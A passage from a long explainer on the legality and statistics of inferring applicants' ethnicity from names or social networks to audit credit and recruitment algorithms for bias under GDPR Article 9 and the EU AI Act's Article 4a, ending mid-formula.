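1. An applicant's name identifies her, so a score linked to it is personal data.
2. Data reveal ethnic origin if someone can deduce it from them (*OT*).
3. The deduction need only be probable (*Lindenapotheke*).
4. The company's purpose and the accuracy of the result are irrelevant (*Meta Platforms*).
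5. Any operation on personal data is processing, however brief. The GDPR's definition includes both use and erasure.

If all five are right, the lender needs an exception even if it deletes each score immediately after adding it to a total. Quick deletion would still reduce the risk of leaks and misuse and help the lender show that it had adequate safeguards.

The CJEU has held that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whatever the stated purpose, which leaves a lender little room to argue that it is exempt because it scores names to protect the people it scores. The GDPR deals with good purposes through its exceptions, most of which come with conditions. If a good purpose were enough to avoid Article 9 altogether, companies could avoid those conditions.

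The fact that an inference is wrong is a weak reason to exclude it from Article 9. A Danish woman who takes the surname Yilmaz on marriage gets the same 0.9 score as her husband, and a false label can harm her as much as a true one. If Article 9 covered only correct inferences, a company would also have to find out everyone's real ethnicity to know which of its files were covered.

The objection is stronger when the inference is weak. If 20% of all applicants have a Turkish background and a particular surname raises the probability to 22%, the lender has learned almost nothing about the person, and a court might accept that the score does not reveal ethnic origin. But a list containing only such scores would be little use for measuring a gap between groups, so any list worth using in an audit will contain some scores that do reveal ethnic origin.

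Aggregation raises a harder question, because the lender can get the totals it wants without scoring anyone individually. Suppose 200 applicants share two surnames.

| Surname | Probability of a Turkish background | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 0.1 | 150 | 90 |

The weighted approval rate for applicants with a Turkish background is

(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90) / (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150) = 27/60 = 45%.

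The same calculation gives about 59% for everyone else. The lender would get the same figures by scoring all 200 people and adding up the scores, so they have the same bias. If the lender first counts applicants by surname and gives an analyst only the resulting table, no record links a person to a probability.

The analyst has a good argument that the table contains no personal data, provided each row covers enough people. The lender's position is less certain, because it knows who has surname A and can look up the probability. But anyone with a customer list and a published name table can do the same, and the CJEU has not treated customer lists as ethnic data for that reason. The method also works badly for rare surnames. A row with one applicant is an individual score, and omitting such rows could remove much of a small minority from the audit.

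### Finding an exception

If Article 9 applies, the lender needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the Article 9 exceptions. A legitimate interest can be the legal basis, but it is not one of the exceptions, so the lender cannot rely on the value of the audit alone. The CJEU also interprets the exceptions strictly.

To rely on explicit consent, the lender would have to explain clearly that it wanted to estimate applicants' ethnicity from their names, and why. An applicant who agrees to that could just as easily state her ethnicity, which would be more accurate. She may also worry that refusing will count against her. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that a company's dominant position does not rule out valid consent, but that it is an important factor in whether users consented freely, and that the company must prove they did. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page from the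 EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), reproduces this part of the ruling.

Relying on consent can also distort the result. Suppose the lender would approve 900 of 2,000 minority applicants and 4,800 of 8,000 others, so the ratio of their approval rates is 0.75. If 60% of the successful minority applicants consent but only 40% of the unsuccessful ones do, the measured approval rate for minority applicants is 540 out of 980, or 55%. If consent among the other applicants is unrelated to the outcome, the measured ratio is 0.92, and most of the gap appears to have gone.

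The exception for substantial public interest must be based on an EU or national law that is proportionate and includes specific safeguards. Preventing discrimination is surely a substantial public interest, but a company still needs such a law to use the exception. The equality directives forbid the lender to discriminate but do not expressly authorize it to process ethnic data to check whether it does. The EU AI Act authorizes some bias testing where it is "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

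The statistics exception also requires a basis in EU or national law, which national statistics offices have but private lenders usually don't. According to the GDPR's preamble, the result of statistical processing is aggregate data, which nobody may use to support decisions about a particular person. An approval rate for each ethnic group fits that description.

Germany is a possible exception. Its Federal Data Protection Act allows controllers to process special-category data for statistical purposes without consent if the processing is necessary and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A German lender could argue that its audit qualifies. A court might decide that the provision is meant for statistics of wider value, or that the lender could have obtained the same figures less intrusively.

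Article 9 also permits processing that is necessary to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception might cover an expert's estimates once a rejected applicant has sued, but it does little for a lender that wants to test its model before anyone complains.

### What the British and French regulators advise

The UK kept Article 9 in its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, but CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020 do not bind its courts. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), pays more attention to certainty and purpose than the CJEU does. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, an inference is likely to be special-category data if an organization can draw it about an individual, intends to draw it, or intends to treat someone differently because of it. The ICO does not regard every list of surnames as ethnic data, but it does regard a list that way if an organization uses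 the names because of the ethnicity they suggest. The lender could therefore store surnames in the UK without an Article 9 exception but would need one to score them for ethnicity.

The UK also has the kind of law that the public interest exception requires. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organizations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. They may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, or process them in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A lender in an EU country without an equivalent law cannot rely on the British one.

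Estimates may be too inaccurate to use even when the law permits them. In November 2024 the ICO reported on its audits of AI recruitment tools, some of which inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names or applications. It found that the inferred information was not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and that companies often processed it without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge.

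In 2007 France's regulator, the CNIL, was willing to accept the analysis of first names and surnames to detect discrimination, under certain conditions, but it opposed a national system of ethno-racial categories. Later that year the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

A French lender that compared applicants with different kinds of names would have to address Article 9, even if it did not sort them into ethnic groups. The lender could read the CNIL's position as support for such a comparison, but that position predates the GDPR and all three CJEU rulings. Comparing "French-sounding" and "foreign-sounding" names also sorts people by apparent origin, whatever the lender calls the categories.

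### Sex, age and nationality

Article 9 does not list sex, age or nationality, so a lender that had not recorded its applicants' sex could estimate it from their first names under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It would probably rely on a legitimate interest. Under the test in *Meta Platforms*, it would have to show that it had such an interest, that it needed the data and that the applicants' interests did not override it. The lender could still unintentionally process special-category data if it estimated the sex of two partners applying together, because the two estimates might suggest their sexual orientation, much as in *OT*.

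Nationality is harder to classify because it can point to ethnic origin. In equality cases such as *Jyske Finans*, neither nationality nor birthplace alone is enough to establish ethnic origin. Data protection law has a lower threshold, and a probable inference can be enough. An applicant's birthplace could therefore fall under Article 9 even if it is not enough to prove ethnic discrimination. The Court has not had to reconcile the two lines of cases.

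Even if nationality falls outside Article 9, companies and public bodies cannot use it freely. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality to assess the risk of errors or fraud in claims for childcare benefits. Nationality is also a poor substitute for ethnicity in an audit, because an auditor relying on it would classify Ismar Huskic, the Bosnian-born borrower in *Jyske Finans*, as Danish.

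### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. An early draft would have limited most special categories to data that directly reveal a characteristic, which would have undone much of *OT*. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, was "quite relieved".

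The published proposal keeps the basic prohibition but adds exceptions. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that one of them, a new Article 9(2)(k), would cover special-category data that end up in AI training sets. The slides in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* describe this as "incidental or residual" processing. The exception would do little for the lender, because estimating ethnicity is the purpose of its processing.

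The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Under its proposal, information would not be personal data for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The change would not affect the lender's own files, because the lender knows its applicants' names, but it might have helped an outside auditor who received the files with codes in place of names.

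On 21 October 2026 the member states, through the Council of the EU, agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they added standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).

The European Parliament is not expected to settle its position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and their camps were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Once Parliament has a position, it must agree on a common text with the Council, and Article 9 will not change until that text takes effect.

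## What Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows and on what conditions

Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows companies and public bodies to process special-category data to find and correct bias in AI systems. The GDPR's public interest exception requires a law that permits such processing, which most private lenders and employers in the EU lacked before Article 4a. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2024) knew of no national law in Europe that allowed it. But Article 4a sets six conditions, which are strict enough to rule out some sensible audits.

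### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act of 2024 originally put this permission in Article 10(5) and gave it only to providers of high-risk systems. These systems, which include tools that screen job applicants and models that score people's credit, must meet detailed requirements because of their purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

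The reason given in Recital 9, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble, is that deployers can also cause bias, as can systems that are not on the high-risk list. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and ends up keeping certain groups away from public services.

Under Article 4a, both providers and deployers of AI systems may use ethnic data to look for bias. If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications and a recruiter uses it to draw up shortlists, the software company is the provider and the recruiter is the deployer. Article 10(5) would have let only the software company use ethnic data for this purpose, although the recruiter has the applicants. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

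The permission covers only AI systems. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a simple hand-written scorecard may fall outside the permission, and decisions by human recruiters certainly do. An employer that wanted to check whether the tool is more or less biased than the staff it replaced would struggle to justify collecting data on the ethnicity of the applicants those staff assessed.

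### One permission comes with a duty and the other does not

| | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models |
| Linked duty | To examine data sets for bias and take measures against it | None |
| Conditions | All six | The same six |

Paragraph 1 supports the duty in Article 10(2)(f) and (g). Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

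Paragraph 2 covers the same kinds of bias but expressly creates no obligation to look for them. A recruiter therefore does not breach Article 4a by never testing its shortlists for bias. It may still breach equality law, since the Dutch equality body held that Meta should have monitored its advertising algorithm.

This division leaves a gap for providers of high-risk systems. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's fairness provisions, observes that Article 10(2)(g) is aimed at a system's input, and that the Act does not define the methods for dealing with bias there. The software company clearly may check its data sets, including how the tool ranks the applicants in its test data, but it is less clear that paragraph 1 lets it collect ethnic data on the people its customers later turn down. Paragraph 2 is not limited to data sets, but it excludes providers of high-risk systems. A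 court might well read paragraph 1 broadly enough to allow this collection. Until one does, it is safer for the recruiter to test the live results, and a lender with its own model can do the same in its role as deployer.

Both paragraphs are particularly concerned with systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If the tool shortlists few people from a minority, the recruiter's clients will hire few of them. The next version of the tool will then use the group the first version selected to learn what a good employee looks like.

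### When the permission began

The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but not the permission in Article 4a. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The permission in Article 4a is now available, though its exact start date is unclear. Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, gives no separate date for Article 4a. It says that Chapter I applies from 2 February 2025, and the consolidated text places Article 4a in that chapter (Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, so the permission most naturally began on that day. However, Recital 9 says the legal basis should apply from "the date of entry into application"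 of the AI Act, which seems to mean the general date of 2 August 2026.

A company that used names to estimate race or ethnicity in 2025 should not rely on the chapter's February 2025 start date. EU courts rarely apply a new rule to the past unless the text clearly requires it, and a start date for a whole chapter is weak evidence that the legislature meant to legalize earlier processing.

Article 10(5) never applied. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 with other high-risk rules, but the legislature deleted it six days earlier. The scholarship on it is still useful because Article 4a carries over the same conditions, but no company tested them in practice.

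For the next year, then, the software company has permission to use ethnic data for a duty that does not yet apply. Under Recital 9, providers should be able to prepare for the requirements in advance, which answers the objection that the data cannot be strictly necessary until the duty applies. The wait could be much longer if the company puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, because the high-risk rules will then apply only if it later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

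### How "strictly necessary" survived

The Commission's 2021 proposal also allowed this processing only where "strictly necessary". It had fewer safeguards, mainly limits on re-use and measures such as pseudonymization or encryption (text quoted in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, 2025). The 2024 Act kept the words "strictly necessary" and required all six of the present conditions.

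In November 2025 the Commission proposed a looser test in its draft of Article 4a, which required only that the processing be "necessary" under paragraph 1 and "necessary and proportionate" under paragraph 2. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle, partly because undetected bias can harm everyone the system later assesses. But they wanted strict necessity for all users of the article. Outside the high-risk list, they wanted the permission limited to cases where the likely harm was serious enough to justify using such data, and they asked for examples.

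Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The final text says "strictly necessary" in both paragraphs, and the permit example in recital 9 responds to the request for examples. The text does not include the separate threshold of seriousness that the authorities had requested. Paragraph 2 covers any bias likely to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights", which could include bias in a great many systems.

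The Court of Justice already reads exceptions to data protection narrowly, so it might have interpreted "necessary" in much the same way. The stricter wording still makes it harder to defend collecting data merely for convenience. Suppose the recruiter's tool shortlists 20% of 8,000 majority applicants and 14% of 2,000 applicants from an ethnic minority. The figures below show how many people's ethnicity the recruiter would need to know to detect that six-point gap with random samples.

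| Applicants in the sample | Size of the gap in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 |

In a sample of 500, the gap would often fall below the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two standard errors. A sample of 4,000 would almost always be large enough to detect it. The recruiter would therefore have trouble explaining why it needed ethnic data on all 10,000 applicants, unless it also wanted to study smaller groups. For example, a minority that makes up 2% of applicants has 200 people in the full file but only about 80 in the sample of 4,000.

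### Other data must be inadequate

Condition (a) allows a company to use special-category data only if it cannot detect and correct bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The recruiter should therefore begin with tests that need no ethnic data. It can check for bias by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It can also invent pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the tool ranks them differently. This test shows whether names affect the ranking, but not whether the tool marks applicants down for schools or career gaps that are more common in one group.

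Another option is to use published figures on the ethnic make-up of postcodes. Van Bekkum considers this for a fictional version of the Dutch student-grant case and concludes that the figures would probably be unrepresentative, because they describe the general population rather than the students who received grants. The same objection applies to job applicants.

Some tools search for clusters of similar people whom an algorithm treats worse than others, without using any demographic data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applies one to the student-grant profile and cites legal uncertainty between the AI Act and the GDPR as a reason for developing such methods. Van Bekkum accepts that an audit without sensitive data can sometimes be enough and can give a first impression of bias. But he argues that an organization still needs to know who belongs to a specific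 ethnic group to find effects on that group.

The word "effectively" means the recruiter doesn't have to settle for a method that cannot answer its question. It also weakens the recruiter's case for using ethnic data where a better method exists. If the national statistics office is willing to match lists of shortlisted and rejected applicants to its own records, as it did in the Dutch audit, the recruiter gets accurate totals without holding ethnic data. A measure based on a social network might also count as "other data".

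### Limits on re-use and access

Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization. The recruiter could store ethnic data under codes instead of names, in a separate table that the ranking software cannot read. If the recruiter estimates ethnicity from names, it has to do so before removing them, so the names and estimates will be together for at least a short time.

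*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes a recruitment example in which a company collects sensitive data to correct a bias and then uses the data for another purpose. The second use breaches the AI Act's strict limit on purpose and the GDPR's rule against incompatible re-use, and probably also the duty to delete. For instance, the recruiter could not use its audit table to invite minority applicants to a careers event, even with good intentions. "Correction" also would not obviously cover adding points to the scores of people who are probably from a minority. That would treat applicants differently because of their ethnicity, and Article 4a creates no exception from equality law.

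Condition (c) requires the company to control and document access to the data, and to limit access to authorized staff with confidentiality obligations. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into questions for compliance staff, such as whether the logs record every instance of access so that the company can detect unauthorized viewing. The questions still use the old Article 10(5) numbering.

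A large software company can meet this condition fairly easily, but in a small recruitment firm, the only person able to run the audit may also be the person who reads applications. The text does not expressly forbid that, but the firm would find it hard to show that it had prevented misuse if the people choosing candidates could look up each candidate's estimated ethnicity.

### The ban on sharing

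Under condition (d), perhaps the most awkward, the data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, this stops the recruiter from giving its ethnicity data to an outside auditor, or even letting the auditor look at it in the recruiter's office.

An auditor working on the recruiter's instructions seems not to be an "other party" under Article 4a, so the recruiter could share the data with it under a contract. The GDPR calls a company that handles data on another's behalf a processor, and does not count it as a third party. Article 4a says "other parties" rather than the GDPR's defined term "third parties", which may mean that its restriction covers processors too. But that reading would also forbid storing the data with an ordinary cloud company, which would make the permission unusable for most small firms. An auditor that decides for itself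 what to investigate is probably not a processor.

A cautious recruiter can avoid the issue by keeping the data, running the auditor's code itself, and giving the auditor only a table of shortlisting rates. If the groups are large, the table reveals nobody's ethnicity. But the auditor then has to trust the recruiter to run the code on the right data, which weakens the independence the auditor was hired to provide.

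The same condition bars the recruiter from sending the software company a file that links each applicant's ethnicity to a ranking. The recruiter knows how applicants fared, while the software company knows how the tool works. The recruiter can instead report group totals and ask the company to find the cause of any disparity. Under Article 10(5), the recruiter could not have done its part of this work.

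Matching by a statistics office is easier to reconcile with the ban, because the recruiter never holds any ethnic data that it could share.

The recruiter could also ask applicants for explicit consent, name the auditor in the request, and rely on the GDPR's consent exception instead of Article 4a. This may be legally riskier for providers of high-risk systems, because the amended Article 10(1) will require their data sets to meet the criteria in Article 4a(1). A strict authority could read that requirement as extending the ban on sharing to data collected with consent.

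### Deletion and written reasons

Under condition (e), the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This requirement suits a single audit better than continuous monitoring. If the software company retrains its tool every three months, a recruiter that deleted its ethnic data in March must collect new data in June to check whether the bias has returned. The recruiter can keep the group totals for comparison.

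If the audit finds no bias to correct, only the retention period limits how long the recruiter may keep the data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore includes a question about whether the company has clearly defined that period.

Deletion can also remove evidence that the recruiter later needs. If a rejected applicant establishes a presumption of discrimination, the recruiter may have only summary tables left to rebut it. The GDPR's exception for legal claims might let the recruiter keep the data once a dispute has begun, but the exception is little help if the recruiter has already deleted them.

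Deleting inferred ethnicity scores gives applicants little protection if the recruiter keeps their names and the surname table used to produce the scores, because it can recreate every score in minutes. For the deletion condition to have any real effect, the recruiter would also have to delete the surname table or restrict its use.

Finally, condition (f) requires the company to write down why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same result. A general reference to fairness would not be enough. The recruiter might write that it needed the ethnicity of 4,000 applicants to detect a difference of six points, that tests with invented applications could not measure outcomes for real people, and that no statistics office would match its lists.

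Equality bodies may eventually see these reasons. Article 77 of the Act, which the European Union also amended, gives them access to documents that companies keep under the Act. They now request these documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The record required by condition (f) probably qualifies, although it is formally a GDPR record. Galina Meister had no right to see her would-be employer's file, but an equality body investigating a similar complaint about an AI tool might be able to see the company's own account of its testing.

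### Is Article 4a a complete legal basis?

Article 4a is clearly meant to supply the exception that Article 9 of the GDPR requires. Whether it also supplies the ordinary legal basis required by Article 6 of the GDPR is disputed.

Two passages suggest that Article 4a adds something to the GDPR. Recital 9 calls the permission a "legal basis", and the amended Article 2(7) says the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected "without prejudice to" Article 4a. But Article 4a says its conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's provisions, and recital 9 mentions compliance only with the public interest exception in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, not with Article 6 of the GDPR. The EDPB and EDPS also consider that all the GDPR's conditions continue to apply, and that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing.

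The two authorities also warned that the word "may" in paragraph 2 would cause uncertainty. They said that if the legislature wanted to extend the duty to look for bias to everyone, it should do so clearly. The legislature instead stated that there is no duty. A company with a legal duty to process data can use that duty as its Article 6 basis. The software company will be able to do so from December 2027, but Article 4a gives the recruiter no duty to rely on.

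The recruiter will probably have to rely on a legitimate interest instead. Applicants may then object on grounds relating to their own situation, and if those who object differ from the rest, leaving them out could distort the results. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a city council that tests its permit-scoring tool, the case recital 9 addresses, would need to base the processing on a public task laid down in law.

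The validity of Article 4a could also be challenged. Van Bekkum explains that a law relying on the public interest exception must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain suitable safeguards. A permission for a few kinds of high-risk system meets these conditions more easily than one for every AI system and model in Europe. If the Court of Justice doubted that paragraph 2 met them, it would probably interpret the paragraph narrowly before it considered striking it down.

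The EDPB and the Commission have been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a first draft could come soon and the final version could follow by the end of the year. The guidelines would not bind the Court, but they could settle which GDPR Article 6 basis the authorities will accept and whether an auditor counts as an "other party".

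### Does it cover guessing someone's ethnicity?

Article 4a lets companies "process" special-category data, but it doesn't specify whether that includes creating the data by inference. The question matters a great deal to a recruiter that has only applicants' names and would have to infer race or ethnicity from them.

The main argument that "processing" in Article 4a includes inference is consistency. The same word in Article 9 of the GDPR is almost certainly broad enough to forbid estimating someone's ethnicity from a surname, so in Article 4a it should be broad enough to permit it. The article's purpose also supports this reading, since a permission limited to existing ethnic data would be useless to the many companies that have avoided collecting any. Van Bekkum describes Article 10(5) as allowing providers to collect sensitive data and mentions inference from proxies as one way organizations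 obtain it, though he doesn't discuss the practical difficulties of collection.

The opposing argument is that exceptions are narrow and that inferring ethnicity is more intrusive than it looks. An applicant filling in a form knows what she is disclosing and can decline, but a recruiter can infer her ethnicity from her surname when she has disclosed nothing about it, and the inference may be wrong. Conditions (b) to (e) protect data once a company has them but do not address whether the data are accurate.

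The wording supports the first argument more strongly. Most of the second concerns whether inference is strictly necessary when the recruiter could ask people instead. A recruiter that has never asked will struggle to show that it is. One that asked and got replies from only a third of applicants has a much better case, especially if it has reason to think the rest fared differently.

### Can a poor estimate be necessary?

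Processing cannot be necessary for a purpose it does not serve. If name-based estimates would show a small gap whether the real gap is small or large, the recruiter has processed thousands of people's estimated ethnicity without learning which is true. An EU authority could find such estimates too inaccurate for monitoring bias, as the British regulator did with some recruitment tools, and conclude that the processing was unlawful.

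To show that its estimates work, the recruiter has to compare them with data from a sample of applicants who have stated their ethnicity. Van Bekkum makes the same point about a technique that generates stand-ins for a sensitive attribute and supposedly avoids the need for sensitive data. Someone probably still needs the sensitive data to check the stand-ins. But if the recruiter's sample is large and representative, it may reveal the gap by itself, in which case estimating everyone else's ethnicity is no longer strictly necessary.

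Estimates can be useful between those extremes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants state their ethnicity. That is enough to check the estimation method but too few to study a minority that makes up 2% of the pool, since only about 20 of them would belong to it. Estimates for the other 9,000 could add information about that minority and help show whether the people who answered are typical. For either use, the recruiter can state in its record how often the method was wrong among the people who answered.

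The accuracy required also depends on what the recruiter wants to find out. The weighted estimate correctly measured the effect of the lender's postcode markdown even though it got the overall gap wrong. A recruiter testing one such rule could defend using estimates too inaccurate to measure the overall gap, provided the rule treats people with the same name and address alike. It would be harder to defend the same estimates as proof that the whole tool is fair.

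## How a social network can reveal unequal outcomes without naming groups

Under Article 4a, companies must consider other data before they process anyone's ethnicity, and a social network might count as other data. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to measure unequal outcomes from a record of who is connected to whom. Unlike BISG, this "group-free" measure does not estimate anyone's probability of belonging to a group.

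The method relies on homophily, the tendency of people who share a characteristic to be connected. If friends often share an ethnic background and a lender's approvals are concentrated in some circles of friends, the approvals may be unequal between ethnic groups. But the pattern may instead reflect differences in education or occupation, which also shape friendships, and this ambiguity causes most of the method's difficulties.

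### Inequality within groups and between them

The method starts with a technique economists use to split inequality into two parts. Suppose six people apply for a loan. Ana, Ben and Cleo belong to one ethnic group, and Dev, Ewa and Finn to another. The lender approves Ana, Ben and Dev and refuses the other three. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

A simple index of inequality is the variance of the outcomes divided by the square of their mean. The mean here is 0.5 and every outcome is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25 and the index is 0.25/0.25 = 1.

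To find the inequality between the groups, an analyst replaces each person's outcome with their group's average, which is 2/3 for Ana's group and 1/3 for Dev's. Everyone is now 1/6 away from the mean, and the index is

(1/36) / (1/4) = 1/9 ≈ 0.111.

The remaining 0.889 is inequality within the groups, such as the difference between Ana and Cleo. Liu and colleagues use the generalized entropy indices, a family of indices that all split in this way. The variance index in that family is half the one used here, but their main theoretical results also omit the factor of one half.

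The between-group part of inequality is often small even when the gap between groups is serious. The lender with 10,000 applicants approved 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants, but only 0.011 of the total inequality of 0.754 is between the groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) tested a language model's job and music recommendations and found a similar pattern: their quality varied more within groups than between them, whichever way it grouped the users.

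The index also weights each group in proportion to its size. If only 2% of the lender's applicants were Black and the approval rates stayed the same, the between-group figure would fall from 0.011 to about 0.001. Liu and colleagues mention that analysts could give small groups more weight, but do not test this.

### Replacing group averages with weighted ones

Without group labels, nobody can calculate the average for Ana's group. Liu and colleagues instead calculate an average for Ana herself, over all six applicants, in which people similar to her count for more. They do the same for everyone else. The weights come from a similarity kernel, a table saying how similar each pair of people is. If K(i, j) is the weight of person j in person i's average, and y(j) is person j's outcome, then person i's smoothed outcome is

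Σ K(i, j) y(j) / Σ K(i, j),

where both sums run over every person j. The analyst then applies the inequality index to the smoothed outcomes.

Before calculating the averages, the analyst divides each column of the table by its total, so that each person's weights across everyone's averages add up to one. Liu and colleagues prove that total inequality then still splits into a between part and a within part, whatever the similarities are. The between part weights each person in proportion to their row total, which is the denominator of the formula above.

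If similarity is 1 between members of the same group and 0 between members of different groups, each column of the table adds up to 3, so every weight within a group is 1/3. Ana's smoothed outcome is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and so are Ben's and Cleo's. Dev, Ewa and Finn each get 1/3. These are the two group averages, so the index is again 0.111. The usual between-group figure is therefore a special case of the group-free measure.

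If everyone is equally similar to everyone else, all the smoothed outcomes are the same and the measure is zero. If each person is similar only to themselves, smoothing changes nothing and the measure equals total inequality, which is 1 here. The measure therefore depends on where the kernel falls between these extremes as well as on how the lender behaved.

### From friendships to similarities

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are all friends with each other, and so are Dev, Ewa and Finn. Cleo and Dev are also friends. Nobody has recorded their ethnicity. The calculation has five steps.

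1. Give each person a position, so that connected people are close together. Liu and colleagues mostly use a standard technique called Laplacian Eigenmaps. It minimizes the sum of squared distances between connected people, under a condition that stops everyone from ending up at the same point. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of a matrix, the Laplacian, that records who is connected to whom and how many connections each person has.
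2. Compare each pair of positions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they lie in the same direction from the origin and −1 if they lie in opposite directions.
3. Rescale these figures to run from 0 to 1, then divide each column by its total. This gives the similarity kernel.
4. Calculate each person's smoothed outcome.
5. Apply the inequality index.

The analyst has to choose how many dimensions the positions have. With one dimension, the six people lie on a line. Ana and Ben are at 0.45, Cleo at 0.32, Dev at −0.32, and Ewa and Finn at −0.45. Cosine similarity is then 1 for two people on the same side of zero and −1 for two on opposite sides, and rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0. The kernel therefore has two separate blocks, one for Ana, Ben and Cleo and one for Dev, Ewa and Finn. The measure gives 0.111, the correct between-group figure, without using anyone's ethnicity.

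With two dimensions, the similarities after rescaling are less clear-cut.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Ewa | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cleo | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Ewa | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |

After each weight is divided by its column total, the weights in Ana's row add up to 1.03, and those for approved applicants add up to 0.65. Her smoothed outcome is therefore 0.65/1.03, or about 0.63. Ben's is also 0.63, Cleo's is 0.59, Dev's is 0.41, and Ewa's and Finn's are both 0.37. The index is now 0.058, about half the true figure, although neither the network nor the lender's decisions have changed.

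An analyst without labels can look to the network for clues about how many dimensions to use. The two smallest non-zero eigenvalues here are 0.20 and 1.17, and the large gap between them suggests using one dimension. The gap is seldom so clear in real networks. Liu and colleagues tried different numbers of dimensions on simulated networks in which people were four times as likely to be connected to someone in their own block of 100 as to someone outside it. They recovered the blocks when they used the right number, and the blocks gradually blurred as they used more or fewer.

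The one-dimensional result also shows that a measure that doesn't use groups may still come close to inferring them. None of the five steps assigns Ana to a group, but anyone can see two blocks of three people in the resulting table. Liu and colleagues consider the approach reasonably respectful of privacy but offer no formal guarantee.

The final number doesn't show who is worse off. The strict-block measure would still be 0.111 if the lender had instead approved Cleo, Ewa and Finn and refused the other three. The smoothed outcomes show where in the network people fare badly, but not what those people have in common.

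An analyst also cannot tell from the number alone whether chance could explain it. The most equal way to split three approvals between two groups of three is two and one, so even random approvals would give at least 0.111. Liu and colleagues do not provide a significance test. The analyst could shuffle the outcomes among the applicants many times and count how often the measure is at least as high as the original value. If this rarely happens, it would show that outcomes follow the network, but not that they follow ethnicity.

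### When other traits shape friendships

Friends often have the same occupation, religion or level of education, so a kernel built from friendships mixes those traits with ethnicity. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can distort the measure in a simplified case. They assume that there are two ethnic groups of equal size, that exactly half of all outcomes are positive, and that each of the other traits also divides people into equal-sized groups.

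Let D be the true inequality between the ethnic groups, p the weight that shared ethnicity adds to similarity, and q the weight that the other traits add. Then the measure lies between

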